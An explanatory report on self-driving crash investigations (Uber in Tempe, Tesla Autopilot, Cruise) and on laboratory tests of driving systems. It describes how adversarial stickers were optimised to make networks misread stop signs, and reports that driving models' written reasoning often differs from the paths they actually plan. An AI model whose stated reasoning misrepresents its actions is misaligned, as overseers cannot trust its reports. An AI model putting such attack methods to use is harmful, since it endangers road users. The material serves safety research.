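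Braking within both limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop from this speed, so the software had to predict the collision more than two seconds ahead. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left enough room, but at that moment the software predicted that Herzberg would stay in the next lane.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

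Volvo later simulated the crash with its own automatic braking system switched on and a driver who did nothing. Volvo ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

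In Volvo's simulations, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later. So an ordinary XC90 would probably have saved Herzberg's life with very little extra warning, mainly because Volvo had designed it to brake hard at once.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars now drove no faster than 25 mph.

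### The operator and automation complacency

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that its software could not. The company told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal. The operator that night, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg. She looked up again about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

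At first, some people doubted that a more attentive driver would have done much better. The dashboard video showed Herzberg emerging from darkness about two seconds before impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, according to Kuang and Fabricant's *User Friendly*. In *Uber Self-Driving Crash*, the blogger jefftk (2019) allowed for the camera's poor night vision but still thought a human driver would not have seen her until the car was about two seconds away.

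The video was misleading. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 194 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in a supervisor's attention when a machine usually performs well. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial work. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

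Templeton's *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (2018) argues that drivers using cruise control stay alert because they have to correct it so often, but that it is harder to keep watching a car that makes one mistake every 100 miles. Uber's cars were rumoured to need an intervention every 13 miles, or roughly once a lap. If so, the system still needed constant supervision, but interventions were infrequent enough to make supervising it boring.

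Complacency may not be the whole explanation. Vasquez's phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so the car's driving that evening can't have made her complacent enough to start the show. She might have come to trust it over the 73 times she had already completed the route in autonomous mode. She might also have broken Uber's phone policy because she expected nobody to enforce it. In the ten months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the policy, even though it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

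### Probable cause and blame

The NTSB concluded that the crash's probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly, and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent, all because of an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

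Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Templeton found this baffling, since Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars.

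Uber's earlier record may have made the change seem safe. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit Uber's. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued that the company had become complacent in the same way as its operator, because the cars were doing so well that a second person no longer seemed necessary.

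The probable-cause statement doesn't include the software's mistakes. Templeton thinks this is correct, because every company's test cars have flaws that would cause a crash if the safety driver stopped paying attention. He argues that blaming those flaws would mean rejecting this method of testing. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge similarly wrote in *The Road to Conscious Machines* that "the failure was human, not technological".

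Human error also includes the decisions of engineers and managers. In its detailed findings, the NTSB criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it, and for not letting the car brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. A company can reasonably test imperfect software if it has a dependable backup. Uber relied on one person as its backup, but it rarely checked on that person, and its software gave an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

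The criminal case was only against Vasquez, the driver. Streetsblog California reported that prosecutors did not charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. PBS's *The Self-Driving Uber Crash* describes research suggesting that people are more likely to blame the driver when a driver and software both make mistakes. That may have influenced public opinion, but prosecutors also had a simpler reason to charge Vasquez, because Arizona bans drivers from watching television.

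### Was it a long-tail failure?

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a book about making AI systems follow human values, presents the crash as a warning about training data. Christian told The Irish Times (*What if AI makes us move in the wrong direction?*) that problems arise when a system's training examples don't match the real world. According to the article, Uber's software was not trained to cope with jaywalkers and could not tell whether Herzberg was a bicycle or a pedestrian. *Blind Spot*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, instead reported that the software was "programmed to ignore jaywalkers".

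In one of these explanations the cause was missing data, and in the other it was a rule that somebody wrote. The missing-data explanation is plausible, but the NTSB did not report what the training data contained, so outsiders can't check how many people pushing bicycles it included. The other explanation is wrong about which rule mattered, because the software never applied its rules for pedestrians to Herzberg.

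Christian also makes a stronger criticism of the design, which the log supports. A car needs to avoid both cyclists and pedestrians, so its safety shouldn't depend on telling them apart.

The situation was also not especially strange. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles if each trip was a full lap. Landsberg noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. The median in Tempe had brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs directed people to the crosswalk.

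Some details of the crash were less common. Herzberg was pushing the bicycle across the road at night, and Schmitt's *Right of Way* suggests that the shopping bags hanging from it might have made her harder for the lidar system to recognise. She also didn't look towards the car until about a second before impact. Templeton noted that people rarely crossed at this spot and that most would have checked for traffic. But Templeton had earlier called recognising a pedestrian walking a bicycle "basic", something any car with a single operator should be able to do on public roads.

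A person pushing a bicycle may still have been an edge case in Koopman's sense if Uber's training data contained few examples. The wrong labels would then be a long-tail failure of learned perception. The death had other causes as well. Engineers can predict that some objects will confuse a detector, even if they can't predict all of them. Yet Uber's software discarded an object's history each time its label changed, so it had the least information about movement when the object's classification was most uncertain.

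Uber could fix this rule without first collecting an example of every unusual pedestrian. Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) notes that Uber had since corrected its treatment of jaywalkers and the loss of tracking history. To improve supervision, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

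*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* reanalyses the crash as a failure of people and organisations as well as machines, which fits the evidence better than an explanation based on missing data alone. Herzberg's death is therefore good evidence that a system of quite limited ability can kill when people give it control of a car, but much weaker evidence that the main danger of brittle AI comes from situations too rare for anyone to foresee.

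### Evidence from one crash

A detailed investigation can show how a failure happened and which precautions might have stopped it. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says flying has become so much safer partly because of the lessons the NTSB has drawn from individual accidents. Other developers can check whether their software loses track of objects when it relabels them, before another person is killed.

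Regulators can learn from a single crash too. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash significantly influenced the testing guidance the state published four months later. The guidance asks companies that test above 25 mph to use either two people in the front seats or one with extra training. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its rules for other companies by November 2019, so they could still test the way Uber had.

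One crash can't show how often such failures happen. Shortly afterwards, Robohub pointed out that American roads had about one death per 100 million miles, and that automated cars had driven far less than that. Their observed death rate was therefore higher, but with only one death, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40 times lower than the observed rate to more than five times higher.

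The crash is also limited evidence about other systems. Templeton's view that all test cars mislabel objects is informed, but the investigation covered only Uber's. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020, as Knowles recounts in *Carmageddon*. Many newer systems use learned planning instead of hand-written rules like those that failed in Tempe, so they may fail in other ways.

The investigators' evidence came largely from the companies involved. Uber supplied the logs and a playback of the sensor data, and Volvo ran the simulations of its own brakes. Investigators could check the car's recorded speed against Volvo's separate recorders, but they had no comparable way to check the logged labels showing how the software classified objects. They never explained why the software first classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

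## Investigations of Tesla and Cruise crashes

The Tempe investigation could not show which mistakes were unique to Uber. Investigators have also examined many crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance systems, and two crashes involving Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023 led to recalls. Some of Uber's mistakes recur in these cases, although the companies and software were different.

### Two Teslas that drove under trailers

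On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling along a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him. Nearly three years later, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died in the same way.

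The following comparison draws on two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Light | Clear afternoon | Just before dawn |
| Time since the driver last switched on automatic steering | About 6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
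| Hands detected on the wheel | 25 seconds out of 37 minutes on Autopilot | None in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Braking or steering to avoid the truck | None | None |

Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from any vehicle ahead, with steering that kept the car in its lane. Both cars also had automatic emergency braking, but Tesla had designed it for vehicles ahead in the same lane. At Williston, the car's data contain no sign that the software detected the truck. At Delray Beach, the emergency brakes needed matching detections from the cameras and radar. According to Tesla, the cameras did not consistently detect and track the truck, and their detections never matched the radar's.

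The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify crossing traffic, a more basic problem than the one Tesla described in its first public statement about the Williston crash. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which makes the crash sound like an edge case. NHTSA asked a dozen other manufacturers, and none had designed its emergency brakes to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. The Delray Beach crash supports the NTSB's explanation, because the sky was still dark and the car was a newer model with eight cameras.

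A truck crossing a highway isn't rare, either. About 100 large vehicles a day went in or out of the farm beside the Delray Beach crash site. In these fatal crashes, the cars encountered an ordinary hazard that was beyond the system's known limits, and the drivers did not step in. The crashes are therefore poor examples of a learned system encountering something nobody foresaw.

Both truck drivers had failed to give way, but Brown had a clear view of the junction for up to 10.4 seconds, long enough to prevent the crash. He had last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, to raise his cruising speed. During the trip, the car had displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and had briefly detected his hands seven times. Investigators could not determine what he was doing instead of watching the road.

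The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention to overreliance on Autopilot, much as it blamed automation complacency in Tempe. The evidence for this is good for the Williston crash but weaker for Delray Beach, where the driver had switched on the automated steering less than ten seconds before impact. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. He may have learned to trust it on his daily commute along that road, but the NTSB did not report where he was looking.

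### Why a known failure recurred

After the Williston crash, Tesla changed Autopilot to warn drivers sooner when they let go of the wheel, and to lock them out for up to an hour after three sets of warnings. These changes made no difference in the Delray Beach crash. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel, when the car would have traveled nearly half a mile. The wheel sensor is also a poor test of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking somewhere else.

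Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads that didn't suit it. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was for highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, with no cross traffic. Both crashes happened on roads with ordinary junctions and driveways, and the Delray Beach road had 34 of them in five miles. But the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. It had classified the Williston road as "preferred" for Autopilot and would have let Brown set a speed of 90 mph there.

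The NTSB concluded that drivers would keep misusing such systems unless the software itself prevented use outside its operational design domain. It considered this feasible because the cars could already identify the type of road from GPS and map data. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in such limits and find better ways to measure drivers' attention. The other five replied with their plans, but Tesla never officially did.

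During the investigation of another fatal crash, Tesla told the NTSB that design-domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe even on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. This position is consistent with the driver's legal responsibility, but it relies on drivers staying attentive, and Brown had been inattentive for most of his last trip.

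NHTSA could have made manufacturers enforce their own limits. The NTSB had asked it to develop a way of checking that they did, but NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so, though it would act if it found a defect. After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB named both Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to check as contributing causes. In July 2023, there was another fatal crash when a Tesla Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia.

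### The Autopilot defect investigation

NHTSA had investigated Autopilot after Williston and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect, since the system had performed as designed. A second investigation, which began after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, asked whether the design itself kept drivers attentive enough. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 of them. In 165 of those another vehicle was at fault, and in 131 there was too little information to judge. The remaining 467 fell into three groups, which NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises:

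| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver switched off automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been in view. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. In a larger set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had been satisfying Autopilot's attention checks, so the checks clearly didn't measure whether drivers were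 ready to respond to a hazard.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving. Autopilot also resisted small steering corrections and stopped steering if the driver overrode it, whereas competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed. This could discourage people from taking part in the driving they were supposed to supervise. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

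In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, about two million in the United States. The remedy was to improve the warnings and make it clearer which features were on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another to assess whether the remedy was working.

### Later investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has since begun investigating Tesla's city-driving system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). One investigation concerns how the system performs when glare, dust or other conditions obscure its cameras. Tesla had stopped using radar in 2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. In the nine crashes that NHTSA identified, one of them fatal, this software either missed the problem or didn't warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also records Tesla's estimate that an updated version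 might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began developing the update the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can seek a recall. Sriram and Shepardson, of Reuters, reported that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. The case was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

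In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with Full Self-Driving on. It initially covered 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A system that can complete whole trips through a city still makes mistakes in situations as common as glare and traffic lights, and it relies on its driver to notice them.

In June 2026, NHTSA began investigating a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver had told deputies that a driver assistance system was on (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In November, Hill and Parkinson found further cases in federal records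 (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). These reports do not establish that the software caused the deaths, since a system can be on during a crash it could not have prevented.

Tesla's driverless cars have no supervising driver to catch such mistakes. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the Cybercabs met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis had been speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. So far NHTSA has made no finding against the cars in either case.

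### Cruise and the articulated bus

In March 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings traced the crash to software that assumed the dimensions of an ordinary bus. She added in IEEE Spectrum that the lidar had located the bus correctly, but the model rejected the lidar data.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, published a somewhat different explanation. He wrote that the car had recognised the bus as articulated but lost sight of its front half, and then responded to the predicted movement of the front instead of the actual movement of the rear. In both versions, the car hit something its sensors could detect, because the software gave more weight to a prediction than to the sensor data. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars.

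Engineers let software overrule sensors because sensors sometimes report things that aren't there, and a car that brakes for all of them is dangerous to anyone behind it. Uber had added its one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Tesla's requirement that camera and radar agree also reduces false alarms, but it causes the car to miss objects that only one of them detects. Cruise's software may have discounted the lidar for a similar reason. Every such filter will sometimes discard a true warning, so engineers have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a real obstacle.

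### The October 2023 crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, as Cruise's cars were supposed to do after a minor collision of that kind. One camera still had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them as part of a person. Pulling over is a standard fallback for driverless cars and is usually the considerate thing to do, but here it was dangerous.

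Koopman (2024) argues in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* that the Cruise car should have been more cautious from the start. It accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk when, in Koopman's view, anyone could have predicted that another car would hit her. He also argues that it should not have moved with a person underneath it. This second criticism is harder to answer, because a careful human who had just hit something and could no longer see the pedestrian would get out and look before driving on. Koopman holds that a good average safety record does not excuse such conduct, just as it does not excuse a safe driver who runs a red light.

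Cruise then made things much worse for itself by not telling regulators about the dragging, which its staff knew about by the next morning. When they met regulators, they played a video of the crash and left the officials to notice the dragging for themselves, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them.

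California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company stopped driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and Vogt resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

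### What crash reports can show as a group

When investigators find the same failure in several crashes, they can rule out explanations that fit only one of them. For example, the Delray Beach crash let them rule out the bright sky. Repeated failures also show whether a company has learned from its mistakes. The second trailer crash is stronger evidence against Tesla than the first, because by then the company had received a written recommendation that addressed the problem.

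In both the Cruise dragging and Uber's Tempe crash, the software first misjudged a person, and then a rule that engineers had written for some other situation made the outcome worse, by moving the car in Cruise's case and holding back the brakes in Uber's. Developers can look for such rules without knowing which rare event will trigger them, by asking what each fallback would do if the software were wrong about the situation.

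Investigators see human supervision almost only when it has failed, so the Tesla cases and Tempe don't show how often it works. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a year and drivers correct 990 of them. The other ten cause crashes, and supervision will have failed in all ten. If the system instead made 20 errors and drivers corrected only ten, the crash files could look the same. NHTSA's figures on visible hazards have this limitation too. They show that many of the drivers who crashed had time to react, but not how many other drivers saw a similar hazard and braked.

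Investigators also choose which crashes to study. Over five years, the ten miles of highway around the Williston junction had 84 crashes, four of them fatal. The NTSB studied Brown's crash to examine Autopilot. Such reports will contain many failures of automation, whether or not automation makes driving more dangerous.

Some crashes never reach investigators. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly sent data about a crash only if it set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. Most other manufacturers relied on customers to tell them about crashes, so Tesla's higher count partly reflected better reporting. For that reason, NHTSA did not rank the companies by number of crashes, and based its defect finding largely on how the crashes had happened. It is difficult to judge crashes this way when companies hide the circumstances. In the reports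 that Popa describes, Tesla redacted the reasons its cars had stopped in live lanes.

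## Laboratory and simulation tests of driving systems

Each crash happens only once, so investigators have to infer what would have happened if something had been different. In a laboratory or a simulator, engineers can run the same system again with one thing changed, such as a sticker on a sign, and count how often the result changes. They can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, which crash reports leave out. These tests are less realistic, so their results may not hold for a whole car on a real road.

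### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which caused neural networks to classify it as a speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

Researchers already knew that very slight changes to the pixels in a digital image could make a network mislabel it. This is harder to do with a road sign, because the camera's distance and angle keep changing and slight changes to the sign may not show up in its images. The team therefore collected photographs of the sign in many conditions and used an algorithm to search for a single pattern that, on average across all of them, pushed the network towards the wrong label. The algorithm also avoided colours that printers reproduce badly and kept the pattern inside a few patches that a passer-by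 would take for graffiti.

The team tried the stickers on two networks it had built. In still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, one network read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time, and the other read it as "Speed Limit 80" 80% of the time. In phone video shot from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames for the first network and 87.5% for the second. The first network labelled every frame of the unaltered sign correctly, so the stickers caused its errors.

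The team had full access to both networks and cropped every image by hand. With rougher, automatic cropping, the stickers' success rate against the first network fell to about 70%. No car was acting on the labels. The networks also only labeled signs, while a driving system has to find them first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack failed against detectors, which both find and label signs, but Eykholt and colleagues soon fooled one with an improved method. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then described altered signs that consistently deceived a commercial car's sign reader in real driving.

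These were deliberate attacks, with patterns that an algorithm had chosen to cause errors. They show that a network can misread a sign that any driver could read, but not how often ordinary dirt or graffiti causes the same mistake.

### From a misread sign to a missed stop

A car approaching a stop sign has many chances to detect it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether adversarial changes to a stop sign would make a complete driving system run it. They filmed printed copies of altered signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. They then made a simulator miss the sign as often as the detectors had, while other software tracked the sign, planned and braked.

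At 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never ran the stop sign, although the most effective attack had hidden it 71% of the time. The attacks mostly failed at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and the same calculation gives 66% for the unaltered sign, because that detector found no stop signs beyond 20 metres. Tracking had protected the car against a crude attack, but when the researchers designed one around the distances that matter for braking, violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

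Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four popular car models past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign recognition, they worked on all three tries. In the original experiments, the attacks had worked on unfamiliar networks 52% of the time on average.

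One likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still responded to it at the right place. Memory makes a car less likely to miss real objects, because an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But memory also makes a car more likely to act on false objects, because a fake sign needs to be detected only once. Even an attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

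The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, so the cars had more time to detect each sign than they would in traffic. Still, these tests help to explain the Tempe crash. Uber's software lost the protection that memory provides each time it relabelled Herzberg, so repeated labelling errors led to a fatal driving error.

Attacks can also affect newer end-to-end planners. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch raised one planner's rate of unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. That test used recorded driving, in which other road users can't react to the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on physical vehicles, where the software must handle the consequences of its own mistakes.

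### Rare scenes from real roads

Most unusual driving situations involve no attacker. Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) assembled 4,021 short recordings of such situations for *WOD-E2E*, including animals and furniture in the road, flooding, and pedestrians who were hard to see in bad weather. They tested their selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

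Trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene out of 10, and a safe path had to score at least 6. A model received the score of the rated path it stayed close to and lost points as it strayed. In one snowy scene, a model chose the same left turn as the raters but took it slightly too fast. No model could score below 4, so a path that ended in a crash could receive the same score as a harmless one that no rater had considered.

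Of six published models, the three that wrote out their reasoning before choosing a path scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, and the other three scored 7.54, 7.72 and 7.78. The top model was also trained with this score as its reward, so its small lead is weak evidence that reasoning helped.

### Driving models that reason in language

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, describes the scene and the car's next manoeuvre in words, and outputs a path or steering commands. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these models particularly promising for rare situations because they draw on broad knowledge of the world as well as driving data.

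In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on about 1,000 scenes with roadworks, accidents, darkness and bad weather. A path scored 10 points if it matched an expert's, 7 if it was right but at the wrong speed, 4 if it was safe but ignored the navigation instruction, 1 if it left the road and 0 if it led to a crash, with deductions for uncomfortable driving. Four models with reasoning averaged 3.1 to 5.1 points, compared with 2.7 to 3.5 for three planners without it.

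The models' driving often didn't match the actions they had written. A model might write that its lane was partly closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then continue straight at the same speed. Across ten models, at least one written action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes. When the researchers had a simple controller carry out the written plan instead, eight of the ten drove better. The other two, both versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, were already the best drivers.

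If written reasoning caused better driving, removing it should make the driving worse. The researchers tested this by removing it from the four driving models.

| Model | Average score with reasoning | Average score without it | Scenes in which every written action matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
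| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |

Three of the four models did slightly better without writing down their reasoning, so that reasoning is apparently not why models of this type tend to handle rare scenes better than older planners. The cause could be their larger networks, their training data or reasoning that never appears in words. The average scores don't show how often each model would have crashed, or how much darkness and bad weather contributed to its errors.

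The test compared planned paths with reference paths but did not simulate how other road users would respond. Simulators can include those responses. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes one set of 220 simulated scenarios that includes fog, night driving, construction sites and jaywalkers.

Reasoning models can also be too slow to control a moving car. In *Patronus*, Pal (2026) found that the reasoning model Alpamayo 1.5 took 8.4 to 24 seconds to respond on a consumer graphics card, with a median of about 11, but planned only 6.4 seconds ahead. At its cruising speed of 18.6 mph, the simulated car travels about 90 metres in 11 seconds. Pal therefore let a conventional planner drive and had Alpamayo choose among paths that the planner had already checked. In 36 trial drives, the car followed its default lane-keeping path 91% of the time and spent 23% of the time waiting for a plan to get it unstuck.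 Better hardware would shorten the delay, though even Waymo doesn't use such models for real-time control.

### Rare-event simulation

Collections of difficult scenes don't show how often a car will get into danger in ordinary traffic. Measuring that on the road would take an impractical number of miles. Plain simulation is also slow, because if one run in 100,000 is dangerous, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs.

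Rare-event simulation makes danger more common and then corrects for having done so. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to a self-driving car sharing a simulated stretch of California freeway with five other cars. The method has four steps:

1. Model ordinary traffic. The team trained the other cars' behaviour on data from real drivers and chose probabilities for their starting positions and speeds.
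2. Define a danger score. The team used the shortest time to collision in each run. In the simplest case, this is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A run is dangerous if the score falls below a chosen threshold.
3. Sample harder scenarios more often. The computer runs a batch, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the probabilities towards the conditions that produced them, and repeats.
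4. Reweight the results. Each dangerous run counts according to how likely it would have been in ordinary traffic, compared with how likely the search made it.

The final estimate is:

probability of danger = (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*₀(*x*)/*p*(*x*) over all dangerous runs

Here *N* is the number of runs, *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in ordinary traffic, and *p*(*x*) is its probability under the harder sampling.

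Suppose a sudden cut-in happens in one ordinary run in 10,000, and the simulator raises that to one in ten. To correct for this, each run with a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a run. If 10,000 simulated runs include 1,000 cut-ins and 50 of them end in a crash, the weighted total is 0.05 crashes in 10,000 runs, or five per million. Without raising the cut-in rate, it would take an average of 200,000 runs to produce one such crash.

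The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. Judging by the reported standard errors, 50,000 targeted runs of a driving system that used camera images gave an estimate as precise as about 320,000 plain runs would have. The search for dangerous conditions used another 20,000 runs. For a simpler system without cameras, the search took 500,000 runs, so the method reduced the total number of runs needed only for the rarest events. Simulations can also run faster than real time and in parallel, and the team estimated the total speedup over road testing at 10 to 300 times per processor.

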